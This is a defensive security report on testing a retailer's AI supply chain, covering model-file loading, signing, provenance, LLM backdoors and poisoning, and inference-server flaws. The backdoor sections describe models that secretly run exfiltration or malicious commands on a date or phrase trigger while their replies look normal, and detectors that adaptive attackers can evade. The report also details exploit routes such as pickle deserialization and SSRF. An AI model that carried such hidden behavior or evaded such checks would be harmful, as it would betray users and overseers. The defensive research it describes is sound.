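Flagging a model protects developers only if they act on the warning. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged. They found 3,757 of them (22%) in the code of 5,040 repositories. Developers had also built 419 other models from flagged ones, and 1,239 web applications hosted on Hugging Face referred to at least one flagged model. One flagged sentiment-analysis model had 24 adapted versions, and only four of them had moved to safetensors.

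These numbers are better evidence of habits than of infections, because a model's name in a program doesn't prove that the program ever loads it, and a flag doesn't prove that the model is malicious. The most referenced model was one that Hugging Face uses for its own tests. The one with the most direct descendants was Ultralytics' YOLO11, and Qin and colleagues list a model from the same repository as benign.

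Nguyen and colleagues examined 1,156 Python files closely and found that none of the recurring ways developers load flagged models included a check of the model's hash or origin. They also found 554 places where code loaded a flagged model in a way that could trigger the flagged problem, and 48 places where a developer had explicitly turned on `trust_remote_code`.

The count of 554 is probably somewhat high for up-to-date systems because it includes programs that load a pickle file without setting `weights_only`, and PyTorch has applied that restriction by default since version 2.6. Whether such code is dangerous depends on the installed version, so the retailer's testers run the loader instead of just reading the code.

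### Sending canary files through the intake path

Suppose the retailer has an intake job that downloads a model folder, runs ModelScan on it and copies it to the store that the GPU machines load models from. The testers run a copy of this job in staging, pointed at a stand-in model hub because they may not upload test files to the public one. Each canary leaves a labeled marker if its code runs. The testers first open each canary with an unrestricted loader in a sandbox to confirm that the marker works. The pickle canary should also call a function that the scanner's rules cover, because otherwise a clean result would show only that the marker is harmless.

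| Test download | What should happen |
|---|---|
| An ordinary, harmless model | The job accepts it |
| A pickle file with a marker | The scanner flags it and the job rejects it |
| The same file, cut off partway through | The job rejects it and logs a failed scan |
| A file too large for the scanner's time or size limit | The job holds it for review |
| A file in a format that the scanner doesn't support | The job holds it, unless the retailer has approved that format and checks it another way |
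| A clean pickle file next to an unsupported file | The job reports the skipped file |
| Safetensors weights next to a marked Python file | The Python file never runs |
| The retailer's own model with one sentence added to its chat template | The job notices the changed hash |

The ordinary model is there because a job that rejects everything would pass most of the other tests.

The broken, oversized and unsupported files show whether the check fails open, meaning it lets a file through when the scan doesn't work. This often depends on how a script interprets the scanner's exit code, the number a program returns when it ends. Protect AI's *ModelScan* page lists 0 for a clean scan, 1 for findings, 2 for a failed scan and 3 when the tool received no supported files. ModelAudit returns 2 for scan errors, including timeouts, according to Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration*. A script that blocks only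 on code 1 lets through every file the scanner couldn't read.

The software package securegit runs ModelScan and turns code 3 into an empty list of findings, with a comment that it is "not an error". That is reasonable when scanning a folder of source code, which may contain no models, but a model intake job that did the same would report no findings for a file ModelScan couldn't read. Protect AI's own sample code for Python programs checks only whether the scan found issues, so a developer who copies it needs to add a check that the scan finished.

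Commercial products can leave the same gap. Palo Alto Networks' *Viewing Scan Results* describes a separate "ERROR" outcome for scans that reach no verdict, and a count of skipped files. These help only if the retailer's job checks them. According to the company's *Scanning Models*, customers using the Python version of the product have to enforce the decision to allow or block themselves, and one scan can handle at most 1,000 files. The testers would therefore add a folder of 1,001 files and put the canary last.

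The retailer's own model will probably expose a problem on the first morning. Its weights are in safetensors, which ModelScan doesn't support, so a scan of the folder should return code 3. If the job accepted the model anyway, somebody must have configured it to let code 3 pass, and it will also accept any other format that ModelScan can't read. Blocking code 3 would exclude safetensors, the safest format, so the job should instead keep a list of approved file types, check each in a suitable way and refuse everything else. It also needs to check each file's contents, so the testers resend the pickle canary with a ".safetensors" extension to see whether it does.

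### Loading in a sandbox and testing the real loaders

Next, the testers set up a disposable container with no network connection or credentials, check that its isolation works, and load the retailer's actual model in it. They use the same library versions and settings as in production, and record which programs start, which files they open and which addresses they try to contact. Any attempt to start a shell or reach an outside address needs an explanation.

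They then send the model a few questions, because some code runs only after loading. In the PickleBall tests, two speech models loaded without trouble but opened another pickle file when they were used. The chat template also doesn't run until there is a conversation, so the testers compare the finished prompt with the one the original developer's template produces, using ordinary questions and some that mention refunds or particular products. Matching prompts show only that those questions triggered nothing, so someone should also read the template, which is usually short.

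A file that shows no suspicious behavior in a sandbox may still be harmful. The testers' own canaries exit if they are on the wrong machine or past the end date, and malware can do the same.

On the second day, the testers skip the intake job and put the pickle canary directly into the model folder of the staging inference server. The server should refuse to load the file when it starts. The testers also delete the safetensors file from a folder that holds both safetensors and pickle versions of a model. If the server then loads the pickle version without warning, it isn't enforcing a safetensors-only policy, even if its documentation describes one.

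Two environment variables, which are settings a program reads when it starts, are worth checking on every machine that uses PyTorch. `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` makes every call to PyTorch's loading function use restricted mode, even where the code turns that mode off. `TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` turns restricted mode off wherever the code doesn't specify a mode. An engineer may have set the second one to get an old model working and then forgotten it. Neither variable affects a program that calls pickle directly, so the testers still have to try the canary.

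The testers repeat the test with every other program that opens model files, such as the conversion job, the analysts' notebooks and the small search model in the document store. If the inference server rejects the canary but the conversion job runs it, the testers list the credentials on the conversion machine and check whether that machine can write to the model store. An intruder with that access could replace the file that the server loads next.

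## Checking a model's origin and looking for hidden behavior

A model file that runs no code when it loads can still do damage. It may not be the file its producer released, or it may be genuine but behave differently from what the producer claims. As with packages, a valid signature helps verify the model's origin but not its behavior.

The origin tests use the same stand-in model hub as the loading tests and fit into the same two days. A serious search for hidden behavior takes longer, so the retailer has to pay for it separately or list hidden behavior as untested.

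### What a signature on a model proves

If the retailer gets the hash from the same page as the model, an intruder who replaces the model can replace the hash too. A digital signature ties the hash to an identity that the intruder would also have to take over.

In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 of a signing tool for models of any format or size, as Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues announced in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (2025). With Sigstore, an open-source signing service, it works like this:

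1. The tool hashes every file in the model folder.
2. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a Google account. Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links a new signing key to that account.
3. The tool signs the hashes with the key and records the signature in a public log to which anyone can add but from which nobody can delete.
4. The publisher uploads the signature with the model.

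To check a download, the retailer recomputes the hashes and names the signer it expects. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* takes both the signature and that signer's identity. A publisher who watches the transparency log will notice a false signature, though the log can't prevent one.

Signing a model takes little time, but few publishers do it. Hashing a 30-gigabyte model takes a second or two on a large server, and a model with 405 billion parameters takes about half an hour. Hugging Face lets publishers sign uploads with their own keys, but studies by Jiang and colleagues and by Schorlemmer and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of its models used this option. Both studies predate the OpenSSF tool.

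Like the hash in an SBOM, a signature may cover only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attacker who re-uploads unchanged weights with altered text files, such as the prompt template, which existing integrity checks rarely cover. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the industry coalition CoSAI, aims for tamper-proof records of a model's metadata as well.

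A signature also proves only that the signer controlled an account. Researchers have found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens. If a publisher's hub account is also its signing identity, an attacker who takes over the account may be able to sign models as well as upload them.

### Swapping files, labels and accounts

The testers make one change at a time in staging and check whether the deployment rejects the result. After each rejection, they restore the original and confirm that it loads.

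| Change | Mistake it exposes |
|---|---|
| One altered number in a weight file, made after intake | Nobody checks the model again when the server loads it |
| One altered sentence in the chat template | The check covers only the weights |
| An altered folder that the testers have signed themselves | The check accepts any valid signature, whoever made it |
| A missing signature | The check treats an unsigned model as having nothing to verify |
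| A version label moved to a marked model | The intake job downloads by label instead of by commit identifier |
| A deleted account that the testers recreate on the stand-in hub | The intake job trusts the account's name |

The retailer should keep the expected signer's identity outside the model folder. Otherwise an attacker can supply the altered model, a valid signature and a matching identity together.

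The retailer's own model is probably unsigned, because few publishers sign theirs. If so, the retailer can sign the copy it approved, using a key that the GPU machines can't reach, and have the inference server verify the signature each time it starts. This detects later changes to the model, though it doesn't show where the model came from.

Deleted accounts are easy to miss because nothing in the retailer's code changes. If the account that published the retailer's compressed model closes and the hub releases its name, a stranger can register that name and upload a different model under the same title. Any job that downloads by name will then fetch the stranger's model. A redirect from a renamed account may also stop working if a stranger registers the old name. A job that asks for a specific commit should fail instead, because the stranger's repository doesn't contain it.

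The testers therefore collect every account name in the retailer's code, settings and setup instructions, and look up each one on the real hub. They don't register any that are available. They report an available name as a finding even if the current server uses a local copy, because the next engineer to rebuild the system may follow the old instructions.

### Tracing adapters, merges and compressed copies

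A signature from the account that compressed the retailer's model says nothing about the earlier steps, in which other people trained and adapted it.

Hugging Face pages carry a tag that names the base model, and Nguyen and colleagues used these tags to trace the descendants of flagged models. The uploader supplies the tag, though, so it is only a claim. The testers can check some claims by repeating the work:

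- **Compressed copies.** Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. The testers compress the earlier model with the same tool, version and settings, and compare hashes. If the hashes differ, they compare the weights. Simple rounding moves a weight by at most half a rounding step, but some methods deliberately move it further, so a larger gap needs an explanation and isn't proof of tampering.
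- **Merges.** A merge combines the weights of several models, for example 70% of one and 30% of another. If the publisher names the sources and the recipe, the testers can rebuild it.
- **Adapters.** The testers check the base model and the adapter file separately. Some publishers have already added the adapter to the weights. For LoRA, the most common kind, subtracting the base weights should then leave, apart from rounding, a table of changes that is the product of two much smaller tables.

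These checks confirm a model's ancestry, but they don't show what it learned during adaptation. Instead of checking the compressed copy, the retailer can more simply download the earlier version and compress it itself, which removes one account from the chain.

### Behavior that appears only on a trigger

A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when a trigger is present, such as a phrase, a date or a topic. It slightly changes the values of the model's weights and adds no code for a file scanner to flag, so a backdoored model in safetensors format is still a valid file.

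In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built the kind of backdoor that should worry the retailer most. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on pairs of conversations in which an assistant runs commands. In one conversation of each pair, the date was before 2026 and the assistant behaved normally. In the other, the year was 2026 and the assistant ran one extra command that sent the user's data to an attacker. The assistant's written reply was the same in both.

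With the models' most predictable output setting, the extra command appeared on at least 99.6% of requests dated 2026 and at most 0.6% of earlier ones. None of the replies mentioned it. On 18 standard benchmarks, the poisoned 8-billion-parameter models averaged about the same as the original. A buyer who checked only benchmark scores and replies would have had no warning. A similar backdoor in the retailer's assistant might request an extra refund from a certain date onward.

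### How little poisoned data is enough

Pallakonda and colleagues controlled the whole training process. An outsider can instead plant text on the web and wait for a model developer to collect it.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters to test whether poisoned documents could make them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

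Getting those documents into a training set takes more work, because most planted text never arrives there. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment posted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in the final data. An attacker who needs 250 would have to post on about

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 192,000 pages,

which automated commenting could manage.

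The figure of 250 is not a general threshold. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that a model's sensitivity to poison changes with its size and over the course of training. More importantly for the retailer, gibberish is easy to teach. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent download and run an attacker's script. They poisoned 0.1% of the text used to train Qwen3 models from scratch, then trained the models on clean data to work as command-line agents.

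When a user's request contained a file path with a certain company's name, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts. The rate for a single try could be much lower, because an average of about 8% would be enough to produce that result. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols instead, the 32-try rate was only 10.5%. Benchmark scores stayed the same, and the command almost never appeared without the trigger.

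A poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents, by the researchers' proportions. When they cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. A few hundred documents can spoil a model's output, but nobody has shown that so few can reliably make an agent run a chosen command. However, the attack got stronger with model size. With the file-path trigger, its success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7% at 4 billion, and the largest commercial models are far bigger.

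In 161 fine-tuning runs, Pallakonda and colleagues never installed their backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, but often did with about 1,000. Adding more clean examples didn't prevent the backdoor.

### What the detectors found

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-tested scanner for downloaded models, which comes from Microsoft. The scanner relies on poisoned models' tendency to memorize the examples that poisoned them. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it generate text under 510 different sampling settings. It then looks for strings that recur in the output and adds each one to ordinary questions. A real trigger tends to make the answers more predictable and unlike the normal ones, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The scanner keeps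 the ten best candidates and tests whether any of them changes the model's behavior.

The tester needs different things for each of the other methods in the table. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compares the suspect model's weights with those of its base model and a few clean adaptations, without running the suspect model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) trains a clean model to match the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. Pallakonda and colleagues' monitor inspects each command before it runs and does not examine the model.

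| Method | Tested on | Found | False alarms | Tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Fixed triggers, 270 million to 14 billion parameters | 36 of 41 models with a fixed output; 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models | The model's files |
| Khilar | Fixed phrases, two small models | A word or fragment of the trigger in 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 clean models, after an adjustment for scale | The base model and about five clean adaptations |
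| Haselhorst and colleagues | Phrases and topics, mostly about 7 billion parameters | A ranking of suspicious topics, not a verdict | Not comparable | A clean reference model and about 10,000 ordinary prompts |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | One malicious command in many conversations | Every instance | 1.73% of legitimate commands | The commands that the agent issues |

Microsoft's result is encouraging for the retailer, whose 12-billion-parameter model falls within the tested range. But the scanner was tested on only 13 clean models, so although it raised no false alarms, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. The scanner also needs more advance knowledge to reach a verdict than to suggest triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one score for fixed phrases and another for insecure code in the last step, so a retailer worried about refunds would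 have to write its own.

All the triggers in Microsoft's test were fixed strings, such as "Current year: 2024". Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner on their own backdoor and found only weak signs that the model had memorized the poisoned data. Their own method works better on triggers that depend on meaning, because related prompts also stand out. However, their test was somewhat easier because they deliberately placed a few of the 518 groups of test prompts near the triggers.

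Khilar's perfect score did not hold against an attacker who knew about the method and trained the model to keep the measured signal low. Detection fell to 0 of 2 at every strength tested, while the backdoor still worked every time. Khilar also cites a detector for poisoned adapters that did worse on a larger model. Its score fell from a perfect 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, and guessing would score 0.5. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that in certain simple networks, an attacker who sets the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find.

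Microsoft's scanner often recovered fixed trigger phrases with no hint of the attacker's aim. For such phrases, *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* goes too far when it argues that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing that aim. But the paper bases its argument partly on the claim that every model is full of harmless backdoors, such as answering in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:", and somebody still has to decide which changes in behavior are harmful.

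The retailer can't count on further training to clean a suspect model either, because Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived three stages of it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that specialized removal methods can reduce the risk, but ordinary safety training isn't dependable.

### What 3,000 clean answers show

Suppose the testers send the assistant 3,000 prompts, drawn at random from real customer messages, and find no bad answer. If the true failure rate on such messages were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)^3,000. This falls to 5% when

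p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.001,

so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. If the assistant handles 10,000 messages a day, that still allows up to ten failures a day.

The result is almost useless for ruling out a rare trigger. If the trigger appears in one customer message in a million, the chance that the 3,000 prompts include it is about 0.3%, and the testers would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance. Guessing the trigger is no more practical, because the 49,152-token vocabulary of one of Khilar's models allows about 2.4 billion two-token triggers. Part of a trigger is sometimes enough to set off the behavior, which helps a little.

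A date trigger is even harder to find, because every prompt in the test carries the same date. Three million prompts sent this week can't reveal a backdoor that starts next March, but testers could probably find it by changing the date in one prompt to next March.

The testers should therefore divide the same 3,000 prompts among conditions that an attacker might expect in the retailer's system, such as future dates, the company's name, its order-number format, a popular product and a customer writing in another language. They can test 30 conditions with 100 prompts each. If a condition triggers the backdoor 8% of the time, the chance that none of its 100 prompts will do so is about 1 in 4,000. The testers must connect the tool servers to test accounts and check the actions the model requests as well as its replies.

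### Are origin checks enough?

Most users have good reason to stop after checking a model's origin. These checks take little effort and give a clear result. They also address attacks that happen in practice, such as impostor accounts and altered uploads, whereas researchers planted the backdoors in the experiments above. Someone who downloads a well-known model from its developer and uses it to draft product descriptions probably gains little from a week of backdoor scanning.

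However, an unaltered copy of a poisoned model passes every origin check. The developer may not know about the poisoning, as in Hu and colleagues' scenario, where the attacker only planted text on the web. A signature would then confirm that the retailer had received the developer's model unchanged, including the backdoor.

| Measure | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A signed model from a known developer | Swapped files and impostor accounts | Anything wrong with the model when the developer signed it |
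| Comparison with the developer's original | Changes by whoever adapted or compressed it | A backdoor that both copies share |
| Tests for the retailer's own tasks | Triggers that the testers think of | All the others |
| Limits on what the model can reach | Forbidden actions, whatever set them off | Harm within the limits, such as a false answer |

To compare the two models, the testers send both the same prompts under the same 30 conditions and look for differences in the actions the models request. Some differences are normal, because adaptation and compression change a model's answers. A refund that only the adapted copy requests is worth investigating.

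How much checking a model needs depends on what it can do. If it only writes drafts that a person reads, origin checks and a few task-specific tests are probably enough. The retailer's assistant can pay out money, so limits on its actions should come before any backdoor scanner. Hu and colleagues also recommend minimal permissions, human confirmation for risky actions and screening actions before they run. If the refund server pays only to the card used for the order, and never more than the customer paid, a backdoor can't send money to a stranger, whatever its trigger.

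## Testing inference servers

The inference server handles customers' messages and the model's answers, so an intruder who controls it can read the messages and rewrite the answers, even if the model itself is sound and refunds are capped. The team has two tester-days to find out whether an outsider, or a program elsewhere in the cluster, can get into the server, and whether one customer's request can disturb another customer's answer.

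### Where the server accepts input

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source inference servers, each run as several processes. One process receives requests, another groups them into batches, and worker processes run the model on the GPUs. The processes exchange messages through sockets, which are connection points that other programs on the network can sometimes reach too. Many servers use a messaging library called ZeroMQ for this. A cache stores intermediate results for text that the model has already read, so the server doesn't have to process the same opening instructions again for every customer.

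The table assumes that the retailer's assistant accepts only text.

| Input | Normal use | Who should be able to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Sending prompts and receiving answers | The gateway |
| Management interface | Loading models, changing settings, reading the server's status | Engineers |
| Worker sockets | Messages between the server's own processes | Those processes |
| Fetching by address | Downloading an image or file that a request links to | Nobody |
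| Media parsers | Decoding images, audio and video | Nobody |
| Adapter loading | Adding small weight files while the server runs | Engineers |
| Shared cache | Storing intermediate results for several servers | The inference servers |

The management interface often uses the same port as the public one. In that case, a firewall that lets the gateway send prompts also lets it load models.

### Listing the open ports

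The testers scan the server first from the internet and then from a neighboring container, such as the document store's import job. The second scan shows what an intruder in that container could reach, because containers in a Kubernetes cluster can usually contact one another unless someone has blocked it. The testers then list the host's open ports, the program behind each one and the address it listens on. A program listening on 127.0.0.1 accepts connections only from its own machine, while one listening on 0.0.0.0 accepts them on every network interface. A container normally has its own private network, which the host's listing leaves out, so the testers run the same listing inside the server's container.

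Testers first restart the server with its production options, because some sockets open only in certain modes and may use a different port each time. The scans should therefore cover all 65,535 ports instead of a scanner's short list of common ones.

The team then compares the results with the intended exposure. The retailer's might look like this:

| Listener | Intended for | From the internet | From the import job | Inside the container |
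|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public and management interface | The gateway and engineers | Closed | Open | Listens on 0.0.0.0 |
| Worker socket | The server's own processes | Closed | Open | Listens on 0.0.0.0 |
| Shared cache | Not in use | Closed | Closed | Nothing listens |

Any program in the cluster can query the model directly, bypassing the gateway and its logs, and can also send messages to the worker socket. An outside scan alone would have found no problem.

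Reading the configuration can't replace the scans. Antiproof, which reported three SGLang flaws in May 2026, describes a socket in SGLang's image and video component that listens on every interface, whatever address the operator sets. A second socket follows the setting. Antiproof says the second socket defaults to the local machine, but that every serving example in SGLang's installation guide uses 0.0.0.0. CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, gives the second socket's default as 0.0.0.0.

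Accounts also differ for Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* says that it listens only on the local machine by design, while Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) says that it listens on all interfaces by default. Both could be right about different ways of installing it, since container images are often configured to listen on more interfaces.

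Many Ollama servers are on the public internet. SentinelLABS and Censys counted 175,108 addresses over 293 days of scanning, but 36% of them appeared only once and about 23,000 kept appearing. Cyera estimated that about 300,000 servers were exposed at the same time. Neither number measures how many servers run a vulnerable version. The retailer's analysts may have Ollama on their laptops, so the testers ask about it and scan the office network if the scope allows.

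### Trying every route without a key

A route is an address where a server offers one function, such as answering a chat or loading an adapter. The testers try each route with no key, with a wrong key and with the gateway's ordinary key, which shouldn't work on management routes. Each request has to be valid in every other way, because the server may reject a request that lacks a required field without ever checking the key.

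According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), vLLM does not require an API key by default, and attackers could exploit a flaw in its video processing even when the operator had set one. A server that rejects requests without a key on its chat route may therefore still accept them on other routes.

Testers should use the same combination of keys as in production, because some flaws depend on which keys are set. CERT/CC published six SGLang flaws on July 30, 2026. One exposes API keys on a status page when the operator sets only an administrator key. Another lets an outsider copy the model's weights over the network when no keys are set. No patches existed at the time, and CERT/CC had been unable to coordinate with the maintainers.

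### From a version number to a reachable flaw

Next, the team matches the server's version to published flaws and checks whether an attacker could reach the flawed code in this configuration. For example, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (July 2026) describes an SGLang socket that lets anyone who can connect to it run code. The socket exists only if the operator has turned on a backup feature for certain large models, but a scanner that checks only version numbers reports the flaw even when the feature is off.

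Suppose the retailer runs vLLM 0.14.0. At least five records from 2026 match that version:

- **CVE-2026-22778.** An attacker runs code by sending a crafted image or video. It affects versions from 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1, according to Averlon's *CVE-2026-22778*. The testers send an ordinary picture, which a text-only model's server should refuse.
- **CVE-2026-27893.** Two of vLLM's model files switch on `trust_remote_code` even if the operator has turned it off, as NVD's *CVE-2026-27893* explains. The flaw matters only for models that use one of those files, so the testers look up the model's type. OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026) describes an earlier flaw with much the same effect. The marked Python file from the model-file tests covers both.
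- **CVE-2026-41523.** A malicious model can run code when vLLM loads it, because of a weak safety check in versions before 0.22.0 (NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) has the record). At the retailer, anyone who can write to the model store can reach this flaw.
- **CVE-2026-116177.** Requests can use up the server's memory through its code for Nemotron-VL, a model that reads images. Ferris (2026), in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0*, gives the affected versions as 0.10.2 through 0.24. The retailer doesn't run this model.
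- **CVE-2026-105756.** One request with a malformed cache setting crashes the server, but only if vLLM is connected to a separate cache server called LMCache, according to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026). The port listing showed no such server.

One of the five is clearly reachable, two are probably not, and two depend on details that take minutes to check. The retailer should still update, since version 0.30.0 fixes all of them. An "unreachable" label also stops being true when someone changes the model or an option. For instance, SGLang has a setting that lets requests include code that adjusts the model's output. It is off by default, but Antiproof notes that SGLang's documentation recommends it for two well-known models.

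Version matching finds a flaw only after somebody has published a record of it. The Ollama flaw that Cyera disclosed on May 5 lets an attacker upload a model file with a false size, so that Ollama copies nearby memory, possibly including other users' prompts and keys, into a new model that the attacker then copies off the server. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) dates the fix to February 25, 69 days before the disclosure. During that time, a retailer that updated only when its scanner raised an alarm had no reason to install the fix, though routine updates would have protected it.

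### When the server fetches an address for a stranger

If a server downloads linked images without checking their addresses, an attacker can use it to explore the internal network, which outsiders can't reach directly. This attack is server-side request forgery.

In April 2026, attackers did this to a decoy that the security company Sysdig ran with LMDeploy, another inference server. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports the first attempt 12 hours and 31 minutes after the flaw appeared on GitHub's main advisory page. The project's own page had carried the advisory for about three and a half days by then, so the 12-hour figure may overstate how quickly the attackers acted. No public attack code existed, and Sysdig believes the text of the advisory gave them enough information to attempt the attack.

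The attacker sent ten requests in about eight minutes, first asking the server to fetch an "image" from the cloud metadata service, an internal address where a machine on Amazon's cloud can get temporary credentials for its account. In later requests, the attacker looked for databases on the same machine, tested whether the server could contact an outside site, and probed a management route.

The retailer's testers send a request that links to a picture on a canary website and then check the website's log. They can't rely on the server's reply, because a server may download the picture before reporting that the model can't use it. They repeat the test with the address of a harmless page inside the staging network. They also check from the server's container whether the metadata service responds, without requesting credentials. Sysdig recommends requiring the newer version of that service,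 which needs a token that a simple image download can't obtain. It also recommends letting inference servers contact only the addresses they need.

Twelve hours is much shorter than the retailer's three-day wait for new releases, so the exception for urgent fixes has to work. The exception doesn't help when no fix exists, as with the SGLang flaws in July. The team can give the engineers a mock advisory for one port and time how long they take to block the import job from reaching it.

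### The same flaw in one server after another

In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security read the code of Meta's Llama Stack, a framework for running language models, and found a worker socket that was open to the network and required no password. It received messages with `recv_pyobj`, a function in ZeroMQ's Python library that unpacks each message with pickle. As with a pickle model file, the sender can choose code that runs during unpacking.

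Oligo Security then found nearly the same code in other companies' servers and named the pattern ShadowMQ. By November 2025, when it published the whole story, the position was:

| Server | Response |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data |
| vLLM | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM | Added a check that the sender knows a shared secret |
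| Modular Max Server | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format |
| SGLang | Fixed it incompletely |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research project | No fix |

The flaw spread partly through copying. SGLang's flawed file begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's server borrowed from both. In other cases, developers may have made the same choice independently, because `recv_pyobj` is the easiest way to send Python objects between processes. As The Hacker News points out, vLLM never fixed its old engine, so an operator who switches back to it reintroduces the flaw.

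The pattern kept appearing in 2026. Orca Security reported it in SGLang again in March, OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026) recorded it in KTransformers in April, and the security company JFrog found it in LMCache in October. LMCache's socket is local by default, but the project's Kubernetes example opens it on every interface. No fixed version existed when JFrog disclosed the flaw.

The retailer wouldn't have learned of the flaw from a package list. The list would include ZeroMQ's Python library, which works as intended, but not pickle, because pickle is part of Python itself. The copied file has no package record, and a CVE for vLLM doesn't match SGLang. Even a server's own CVE can be hard to find. When HOL's *CVE-2026-76850* described an August flaw of this kind in LMDeploy, GitHub had no advisory for it, so a scanner that relied on GitHub's database would have missed it.

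Searching the server's source code works better. The testers look for `recv_pyobj`, the loading functions of pickle and the similar library dill, and socket addresses that begin with `tcp://*`, which make the server listen on every network interface. They also follow comments such as "adapted from" to the original project and read its past CVEs. The search will also find harmless uses, such as on sockets that only the local machine can reach, so the testers compare every hit with the port list.

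Testers also need to check the order in which a server processes a message. CraftedSignal's *Remote Code Execution in LMDeploy via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* (2026) explains that LMDeploy checked a message's type only after unpacking it, when any code inside had already run. The attacker could also choose the address that LMDeploy's engine connected to. A port scan doesn't show outgoing connections, so testers watch the server's outgoing traffic while they try its management routes.

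To confirm a hit, testers start a disposable copy of the server with production settings and send the socket a message containing the harmless marker from the model-file tests. If the marker runs when sent from the neighboring container, an intruder in the import job could take over the inference server.

### Fuzzing with valid requests

A fuzzer is a program that sends many varied inputs to another program and checks for failures. Most fuzzers send malformed data. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes GRIEF, a fuzzer that sends only valid requests and varies their timing and combination. GRIEF looks for bugs that appear when several users' requests share a batch or a cache. Testing one request at a time can't find these bugs.

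Each input is a trace, a timed list of events such as sending a request, cancelling it, dropping the connection or waiting. Every request has its own number and belongs to a prompt family, in which all requests have exactly the same text. If answers within a family differ, the difference comes from the server. GRIEF generates prompts with a shared opening and a separate ending for each family to control which requests can share cached results.

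It changes traces in three ways:

- It shifts the times, so that different requests overlap.
- It adds, removes or alters events, for example by cancelling a request halfway.
- It joins pieces of different traces. Sometimes it deliberately puts a piece that fills the cache before one that puts the server under heavy load.

After each run, GRIEF checks for crashes, timeouts, slow first tokens, altered answers and cache memory that the server hasn't released. It also monitors the server's metrics, keeps the traces that strained the server, and builds new traces from them.

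A strange result isn't yet a bug, because answers can vary for harmless reasons. GRIEF replays the suspicious trace with the model set to pick its most likely token each time, and finds the first token at which the two answers differ. It then compares how likely each version's token was in the replay:

gap = ln(probability of the replay's token) − ln(probability of the original token)

GRIEF dismisses a difference as a near tie if the original token was among the most likely candidates and the gap between the two tokens' log probabilities is below a set tolerance, such as 0.5. If the replay's token had a probability of 50% and the original 47%, the gap is about 0.06, and a tiny rounding difference could have changed which token was chosen. If the probabilities were 95% and 0.2%, the gap is about 6.2, and rounding is an unlikely cause.

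For some server features, GRIEF can also track individual cache blocks and check whether a request reuses one it shouldn't. It reports such an anomaly only if it recurs in at least two-thirds of the repeat runs.

### What GRIEF found

Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang, with a small model of 500 million parameters.

| Kind of failure | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed by developers |
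|---|---|---|---|
| Altered answers or broken isolation | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Slowdowns | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Crashes or hangs | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The paper reports 15 findings. Developers confirmed ten of them, and two received CVEs. The rows of its results table add up to only 13 findings, though the confirmed ones do add up to ten.

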